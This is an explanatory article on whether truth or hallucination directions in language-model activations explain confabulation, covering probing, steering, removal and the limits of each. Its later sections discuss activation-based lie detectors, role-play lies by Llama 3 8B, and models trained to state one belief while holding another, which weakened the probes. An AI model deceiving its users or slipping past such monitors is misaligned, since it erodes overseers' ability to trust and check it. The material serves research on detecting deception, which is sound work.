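# Truthfulness and hallucination directions in the residual stream as an explanation of confabulation in language models

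## Residual streams, directions and confabulation

Language models sometimes produce text that is false or unsupported by the document they were given. Researchers call this hallucination, whatever its cause. Confabulation is the kind of hallucination in which a model invents specifics about something it has no knowledge of. In *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025), for example, Llama 3 listed the early signs of a medical disorder that the researchers had made up.

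Several groups have proposed explaining confabulation through a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. On this account, one direction in the space of these numbers, or a small set of individual units, corresponds to truth or to invention, and the model confabulates when its activations fall on the wrong side. A truth direction separates true from false statements that someone gives the model, while a hallucination direction separates the model's own invented or unsupported output from its supported output. If either direction caused confabulation, engineers could monitor it while a model writes, and perhaps weaken it. But a direction can also accompany inventions without causing them, and most of the difficulty lies in determining whether it is a cause.

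### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that researchers in this field often use, has a list of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on English text. Training adjusts the model's weights, its billions of stored numbers, so that it predicts the next token of existing text. To write, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, a program picks one and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. This procedure always yields a next token, even after a name that never occurred in training. Unless further training has made an admission of ignorance likely at that point, the model may well continue with a string of specific details.

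The model looks up each token in a table to get its starting vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through 32 layers, each with two blocks.

- An attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has 32 parallel parts, or heads. Each head computes how much weight to give the current token and every earlier one, and brings over a weighted mixture of what their vectors hold. That is how the vector at "James" comes to hold something about "LeBron" as well.
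- A feed-forward block works on each position separately. It has 14,336 units, or neurons, each of which computes one number from the vector and contributes that multiple of a fixed vector of its own. Over 32 layers this makes 458,752 neurons.

Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. With e for the starting vector, and a and m for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, the stream at one position after layer n is

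h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

After the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream is a sum of 65 vectors. The model rescales this sum, multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

A block's contribution stays in the stream until a later block cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this cancelling. They also point out that the individual entries of the vector have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A researcher looking for a concept therefore has little reason to expect it in any single entry, and instead looks for a direction, a unit vector that may mix all 4,096 entries.

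*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that every block in Llama 3.1 8B normalises its input, rescaling the stream to a standard size before using it. If an experimenter adds a very large vector to the stream, the rescaling shrinks everything else, so the model's behaviour may result as much from the lost information as from the added vector.

### Concepts as directions

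The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses this as the sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the text. Work on truth needs to allow a concept to be present to a greater or lesser degree, so the sum becomes h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and each x is an amount.

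Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false because some models place, for example, the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that failed the test was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to limit each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs, and to specify whether they mean that the feature is readable or that the model uses it. By that standard, "language models have a truth direction" is too loose to test, while "at layer 15 of Llama 2 13B, a linear classifier separates true from false statements about cities" is specific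 enough.

A residual stream of 4,096 numbers can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs far more concepts than that. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a model can in principle store more, because the number of features that a layer can hold, and that a linear readout can still recover, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But the directions of these features then overlap, so a reading along a truth direction will also pick up a little of any other feature that points partly the same way.

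The experiments on truth and hallucination use four operations. Let h be the residual stream at one position and layer, and let w be a unit vector. The reading of h along w is the dot product w · h.

- A linear probe is a classifier that learns its direction from labelled activations. In the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability of the label "true" is σ(w · (h − μ)). Here μ is the average activation in the training set, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The w that training produces can have any length; dividing by that length gives the direction.
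- The difference of class means is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. Dividing θ by its length again gives a direction, and there is nothing to train.
- Steering replaces h with h + αw, for some strength α, and lets the rest of the model run.
- Removal replaces h with h − (w · h)w, which sets the reading to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w alone.

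As a two-dimensional example, suppose true statements have an average activation of (4, 5) and false ones (1, 1). The difference of class means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8). A new statement with h = (1, 2) has a reading of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The midpoint between the class means has a reading of 3.9, so the statement lies 1.7 on the false side, and a probe with this w and that midpoint as μ gives it a probability of about 0.15 of being true. Steering by 3 moves h to (2.8, 4.4), which raises the reading to 5.2 and the probability to about 0.79. Removing the direction from the original h gives (−0.32, 0.24), which has a reading of 0.

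A reading of zero is further towards the false side than the average false statement's reading of 1.4, so setting the reading to zero makes every statement look very false. An experimenter who wants to erase the distinction between true and false statements without this effect does better to set the reading to the midpoint, 3.9, which puts h at (2.02, 3.36). Two papers that report "removing" a direction may therefore describe quite different changes to the model.

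Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that a trained probe can miss the truth direction when another feature overlaps with truth, because training tilts w away from that feature to classify more cleanly. The difference of class means does not tilt in this way. Removing the component along this difference also makes the class averages coincide, and Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. In the example, the averages (4, 5) and (1, 1) both become (0.16, −0.12). Removing a trained probe's direction generally does not guarantee this, and a second probe may find the same information in another direction.

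Removal at one layer also doesn't stop later blocks from writing along w again. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, avoid this by editing the weights. They subtract the part parallel to the direction from each row of every matrix that writes to the stream, so no block can add anything along it.

### Four properties behind one word

Papers on "truthfulness" and "hallucination" directions study at least four different properties.

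Marks and Tegmark study the truth of statements that the model reads. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false no matter who wrote it or what the model does next. Experimenters usually take the activation at the final full stop, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence.

The correctness of a model's own answer is a different property from the truth of a statement. Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude it. In their scheme, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also exclude cases in which a user tells the model to answer incorrectly and it complies by placing Paris in Egypt. The sentence is then false, but the model has not made a mistake. Poulis and colleagues also treat studies of output correctness as a separate line of work from their own.

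Another factor is whether the model has learned about the entity in the question. It can have learned many facts about the basketball player LeBron James but none about "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They read the activation at the last token of the name, before the model starts its answer.

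Finally, a text may or may not be supported by a document the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of it stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine.

Only the model's knowledge of the entity is part of the definition of confabulation. Invented details are nearly always wrong, but wrong answers are often not invented. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists that require a choice between two candidates, and separately asked for the two facts that determine the answer. When one version of Claude chose wrongly, it had answered both of the separate questions correctly about 61% of the time. Ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of the errors.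 A probe that predicts wrong answers on data like these is therefore mostly predicting something other than missing knowledge.

A direction that tracks whether statements are true is relevant to confabulation only if the model computes the same property for its own text as for text it reads, and does so early enough to affect what it writes. The timing condition is not trivial, because a model commits to an invented birthplace before there is a complete sentence to evaluate. A direction that tracks whether a document supports a statement mostly concerns a different failure, though a summariser that fills a gap in its source with made-up details involves both failures.

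### What a causal explanation has to show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about model internals using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence at one level is not enough to support claims at the next. The scheme leads to five claims about a direction that supposedly explains confabulation, each harder to establish than the last.

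1. A probe can read the direction. To test this, researchers train a probe on labelled activations and score it on fresh examples of the same kind. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the information is there, and no more. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, could read the beginnings of phrases from BERT, an early language model from Google, with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the commoner class. When they removed that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

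2. The reading transfers. Here researchers train the probe on one kind of data and score it on another, say statements about cities first and translations of Spanish words afterwards. A probe that fails may have learned only that "Beijing" and "China" tend to go together. For confabulation the transfer that counts is from statements the model reads to answers it writes. Even perfect transfer is still an association.

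3. Steering along the direction changes behaviour. Marks and Tegmark measure such a change as a share of the gap between the two classes. Let P be the probability that the model labels a statement TRUE minus the probability that it labels it FALSE. The measure for false statements is then (P after steering − P before) / (P for true statements − P before), so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements just like true ones. Steering needs a good control, because almost any push does something. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint planted in the question. In the strongest case a direction recovered the hint almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95), and editing along it moved the output more than editing along a random direction of matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to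 scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. And even a clean result shows only that the direction can move the output. One can move a car by pushing it, too, without learning how the engine works.

4. Ordinary answers depend on the direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) splits this into necessity, which researchers test by removing a component, and sufficiency, which they test by patching: they copy the component's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it, and check whether the behaviour appears. Removal needs its own control. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated one of the BERT experiments, on grammatical relations. The original method took 779 projections and cut word prediction from 94% to 9%, which looks decisive until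 one learns that 779 random projections cut it to 5%. With differences of class means they needed only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79%, while 41 random directions left it at 94%, and that is real evidence of use.
   
   A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret. In preliminary experiments for *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a probe read a hallucination direction with about 80% accuracy, yet projecting it out during generation did not prevent hallucination, because later layers rebuilt the signal. The direction may have been a mere readout, as that paper concludes, or the model may use it and have several ways of computing it. Eftekharizadeh would allow only the verdict "not established" in such a case.

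5. The direction explains why a given invention occurred. Suppose a model has invented a birthplace for Wilson Brown. The test is to rerun that same prompt with the reading set to the value it takes for a comparable name in a run where the model declined to answer, and to see whether the birthplace disappears and the rest of the behaviour stays put. Researchers would also want to know what produced the reading in the first place, and how much of the effect of the unfamiliar name passes through the direction. That last quantity is mediation, and measuring it usually takes a study of the whole circuit, the chain of heads and neurons from the name to the answer. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims of this sort largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and warn that success on one prompt does not carry over to others unless one has a model of the structure behind it.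 Averages do not settle the matter either: a removal that halves the rate of invention over a thousand prompts leaves open whether the direction had anything to do with Wilson Brown.

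## Probes trained on true and false statements

Most of the search for a truth direction took place from 2022 to 2024, on models far weaker than current ones. It showed that a probe can detect something very like truth in the residual stream, and that steering along the direction can change a model's true/false judgements. It also produced the main objection to all such work, that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with truth.

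### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to train a probe without labels, since people cannot label statements whose truth they don't know. CCS starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into a contrast pair, with one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups.

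A linear probe then turns the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training looks for the probe with the lowest value, averaged over all pairs, of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises probabilities near 0.5. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.25. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so a probe that calls every true text false and every false text true can have as low a loss as one that gets them all right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored both ways of reading the probe and kept the better one, which makes 50% the lowest possible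 accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one of the two options, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations seemed to hold the right answer even when the output was wrong. Burns and colleagues note that a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop rather than the wrong answers.

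Two details limit how far these results apply to today's chat models. Only one of the models, GPT-J, was a pure next-token predictor of the kind described earlier, and CCS reached just 61.7% on it. Several of the datasets also have little to do with facts, since the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or to identify a text's topic.

### Labelled statements and control tasks

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements, labelled true or false, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so that the atomic number of hydrogen became 34. Their classifier is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it does not define a single direction. They trained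 it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT itself, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and taking the one with the highest score as the model's answer.

A network of this size can memorise many training examples, so a high score might reflect the classifier's capacity rather than information in the activations. Azaria and Mitchell checked this by shuffling the labels and training again. Accuracy on the training data was 62.5% with shuffled labels and 86.4% with the real ones, so memorisation alone could not explain the higher figure.

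The more general form of this check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs: "walk" might always count as an adjective. They relabel the whole text in this way, train the same kind of probe on it, and compute

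selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control task's labels are random, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task therefore provides almost no evidence about the model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason later work on truth preferred linear probes.

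Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a control task hardly resembles the real task, because its best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had scored as highly selective on other tests still got 74.48% on random word labels. This is possible because activations contain the identity of the word, which determines its random label. Since computing a difference of class means involves no training that could memorise labels, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests such directions differently. It compares them with directions computed from shuffled labels and with random directions, and measures how far the real score lies outside the spread of each.

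A control task, which trains the probe on random labels, detects memorisation but not reliance on a feature other than truth. A probe that uses some other real feature of the activations also does badly on random labels, so it looks highly selective.

### The negation failure

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model, and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When trained on affirmative statements about other topics, the classifier correctly labelled 81 to 83% of affirmative statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41% of the negated versions.

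That is worse than guessing, since a probe that had learned nothing relevant to negated sentences would score about 50%. This probe was using a feature that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains the word "not". Adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to between 53 and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably found a feature that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences, rather than truth itself.

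### Simple statements and a causal test

Marks and Tegmark replied with cleaner data. They used fixed templates to write statements on topics the models can almost certainly handle. Of these, 1,496 place a city in a country, 354 translate a Spanish word, and others compare two numbers. They also added versions of the city and Spanish statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

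Marks and Tegmark worried that a probe might detect whether a text is probable rather than whether it is true. Negation separates the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it would make the sentence false. Truth and log probability correlated at 0.95 for the affirmative Spanish sentences and at −0.89 for the negated ones. They also built 10,000 non-factual texts that end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these apart did worse than chance on some of the negated statements, so the truth probes must be using something besides probability.

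To find out where in the model to look, they used patching. One prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt had Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. For each position and layer in turn, they copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and recorded how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. In Llama 2 13B, three places mattered:

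- the city's name, where the stream presumably holds which city it is
- the last word of the statement and the full stop after it
- the end of the prompt in late layers, where the model's answer is already in place

Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth in the residual stream at the full stop, using layer 15 for Llama 2 13B. Probes trained there on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations, in both the 13B and 70B models. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have so little in common that it's hard to think of a shallow feature that would explain this result.

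They then tried to flip the model's judgement. The model saw two labelled Spanish examples and a third statement to label, while they added the probe's direction to the stream around the end of that statement, or subtracted it. The results for Llama 2 13B, as a share of the gap between true and false statements, were:

| Training data | Method | False judged true | True judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
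| Cities | Trained linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Trained linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Number comparisons, both directions | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

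The best direction comes from city names and nearly reverses judgements about Spanish words. This effect is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. The trained linear probes classified the Spanish statements about as well as the differences of means did, but changed the output far less.

Some of that advantage may come from the size of the push, however. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that its probe would give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. A direction at 60 degrees to the difference of means therefore gets a push only half as long as one along the difference of means. The last row of the table shows a more troubling result. The direction for likely text classifies truth poorly, but it moved false statements 70% of the way to true. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the cause is the strong link between truth and probability in affirmative Spanish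 sentences, but they list the result among those they cannot explain. In Llama 2 70B, the same direction reached 0.68 and 0.27, compared with 0.81 and 0.95 for the direction from cities and their negations.

The model's task is also to judge a statement already in the prompt. The experiment shows that the residual stream at the full stop influences this judgment. It doesn't test whether activation along the same direction influences which facts the model writes when it isn't asked to judge anything.

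### Two directions and four sentences

Marks and Tegmark had shown that training on negated as well as affirmative sentences helps, but not why. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They describe the activation a for a statement on a given topic as

a = μ + τG + τsP

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in every case. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

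For an example with easy numbers, suppose that G and P are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4, so that G = (3, 0) and P = (0, 4). A probe that sees only affirmative statements finds true ones at (3, 4) and false ones at (−3, −4), relative to the average. It learns the direction from one to the other, which is (0.6, 0.8). Four sentences about Paris then give these readings:

| Sentence | a − μ | Along the affirmative probe | Along G | Along P |
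|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−3, −4) | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (3, −4) | −1.4 | 3 | −4 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−3, 4) | 1.4 | −3 | 4 |

The affirmative probe classifies the first two sentences correctly by a wide margin and the two negated ones incorrectly by a small margin. It cannot separate G from P because s is always +1 in its training data, so only their sum, G + P, can be learned. Adding negated sentences to the training data makes it possible to learn G − P as well, which is (3, −4). G is half the sum of G + P and G − P, and P is half their difference. Two directions are therefore needed to describe the activations, but once the data have separated them, G alone labels all four sentences correctly.

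The readings along P are positive for both sentences that pair Paris with France and negative for both that pair it with Japan, whatever the sentence asserts. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that a feature like "close association" might explain why statements and their negations separate along different axes. In Llama 2 13B, they found that the two axes point in opposite directions in early layers, are perpendicular in middle layers, and align in later ones. The formula accounts for this pattern. The axes are G + P and G − P, and their dot product is |G|² − |P|², so they oppose each other where P is much larger, are perpendicular where the two are equal in size, and align where G is much larger. A plane in which both directions matter should therefore appear only at certain layers.

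Bürger and colleagues fitted G and P to Llama 3 8B at layer 12, using statements on six topics in affirmative and negated form. On held-out topics, G separated true from false statements well in both forms, while P got nearly every negated statement wrong, as the formula predicts. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. To check for further directions, they averaged the activations by class and looked for the axes of greatest variation. Two axes accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variation, and adding sentences with "and" and "or" produced no notable third axis. But after they removed both G and P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so individual topics apparently have their own features that correlate with truth.

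Their full classifier measures G and adjusts its threshold using a further direction for whether the sentence is negated. On unseen topics it scored 93.9%, and an ordinary linear probe trained on the same mixture of sentences scored 94.5%, so the negation failure was fixed mainly by the training data. The full classifier did better than the linear probe on less familiar material. It scored 75.1% against 70.2% on sentences with "and" or "or", and 95% against 79% on 104 clear lies and honest replies that Llama 3 8B produced in role-play, for instance as an estate agent selling a house with termites.

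### Truth or something that goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann's larger argument would apply even to a probe that handled negation perfectly. A probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. Such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and present in textbooks. A probe for "true and commonly believed", or for "believed by most Westerners", would therefore do about as well on the existing datasets as a probe for truth. Better data can rule out particular alternatives, as Marks and Tegmark ruled out probability, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone can rule them all out and still label the sentences reliably. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with their own statements.

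CCS was supposed to avoid this problem by using logic instead of labels, but logical consistency is a weak constraint. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, is also 1, and the same holds for any other added property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, then the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0 and the feature gets a perfect score.

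The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, and training might still find the good one, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They wrote prompts that asked whether a film review was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Without the added words, CCS and two other unsupervised methods recovered the reviews' sentiment from the activations of Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. With them, the methods' accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead identified which word had been added with 100% accuracy, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

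In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but less prominently. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but nearly half the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts those views applied to.

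Levinstein and Herrmann got worse results than Burns and colleagues, even without such distractions. On simple facts and their negations in LLaMA 30b, their CCS probes reached a very low loss but only 50 to 57% accuracy. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", although CCS subtracts each group's average activation, which should have hidden it. A simpler linear probe did no better, reaching 53 to 56% accuracy in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short version of their paper.

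They also object that a probe can extract accurate information that the model itself never uses. They give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast prices very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require that a pattern of activations carry information about truth, that the model use the pattern for its task, and that the pattern be capable of being wrong. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that the model uses such a pattern, at least for labelling statements.

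### From statements to inventions

Probes' high accuracy on held-out topics shows that when a model reads a simple statement about something it has learned, its activations usually depend on whether the statement is true. This difference could help explain errors in which a model contradicts its own stored facts.

The false statements in these datasets nearly all conflict with something the model has probably learned. For example, a statement may place Denver in Vietnam when the model has seen it placed in Colorado. An invented birthplace for Wilson Brown doesn't conflict with any fact the model has learned. The probe's training data doesn't determine how it will classify such a sentence, and rival interpretations of the probe predict different results. If the probe detects conflict with stored facts, it may classify the invention as true. If it detects how widely believed a claim is, it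 will classify the invention as false, along with true statements about obscure people.

The earliest results on text that a model wrote itself were discouraging. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual statements, and three people who checked them found that about half were true. The classifier's accuracy was 56 to 64%, depending on the layer. It labeled roughly 70% of the statements true, and they suspected that it might accept anything that sounds plausible, as invented details usually do. Setting the threshold on some of the model's own statements raised accuracy to 71% at the best layer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its output is true. Probes trained on a model's own answers can test that claim better than statement probes can.

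Success at detecting lies doesn't show that a probe can detect confabulation either. The estate agent's prompt mentions the termites, so the lie contradicts information the model was given. Even lies are harder to detect than the 95% suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on models trained to hold one belief and state another, and the activation probes' scores dropped sharply.

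Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that begins a sentence with "Tiztoutine has a population of". Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco, and if its population never occurred in the training data, the model can only guess a number. The probes in this line of work read the end of the statement, after the number has appeared.

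## How far a truth direction carries over to other statements

Truth probes often fail on statements unlike those in their training data, although a probe that has learned truth should work on those too. The model may have no general truth direction, only separate features for different kinds of statement, or it may have one that the training data was too narrow to pick out.

In Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements, the bigger number comes first in every true statement and second in every false one. A probe trained only on these can learn "the first number is bigger" instead of "true", and it will then label "smaller than" statements backwards. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. After training on "larger than" statements, the wording classifier labels 0% of "smaller than" statements correctly, compared with 7% for the probe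 on Llama 2 13B and 55% for the probe on Llama 2 70B. After training on both kinds, the wording classifier labels only 49% of the Spanish translations correctly, while the probes did well on them.

### From single facts to counting

Most earlier studies used simple facts and a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer, on nine tasks of increasing difficulty. They used the chat versions of four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B) and give the most detail on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column below shows the share of total variance in that model's activations that lies along the probe's direction at layer 25.

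| Task | What it requires | Example | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Munich, Paris, Dortmund, Beijing | 1.1% |
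| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Munich, Paris, Berlin, Beijing, Boston | 1.1% |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

For F0 to F3, probes become almost perfect in early to middle layers. For arithmetic and the longer lists of cities, a readable direction appears in much later layers. The two-city lists behave like simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. When Poulis and colleagues varied the list length, the AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

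Transfer fails at the same point. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts works well on negations, conjunctions and two-city lists, but not on longer lists. Training on two-city lists doesn't help. That probe scores 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. In arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with two operations scores below 0.65 on problems with three.

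The factual tasks all draw on the same cities and countries, so missing facts can't explain these failures. Statement length might, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge, because the harder tasks use longer statements. They also didn't examine the models' own answers. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't count German cities in one pass, its activations don't encode whether a claim about the count is true, and a probe's failure on that claim isn't evidence about whether truth has a general direction. This limit probably matters less for confabulation than for a long calculation, since an invented biography consists mostly of simple claims.

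### Depth and negation

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for single facts is nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on negated statements is about 0, so it ranks almost every false one above every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe performs well on negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues explain the change by measuring how much of the truth-related variance the polarity-sensitive and general directions of Bürger and colleagues account for at each layer. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounts for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share then declines. The two-dimensional plane therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing of a sentence,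 and a probe from an early layer can be nearly perfect on its own data even if it doesn't detect anything like truth.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in its chat version. They conclude that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the failure on negated statements reported by Levinstein and Herrmann came from the model rather than the probes.

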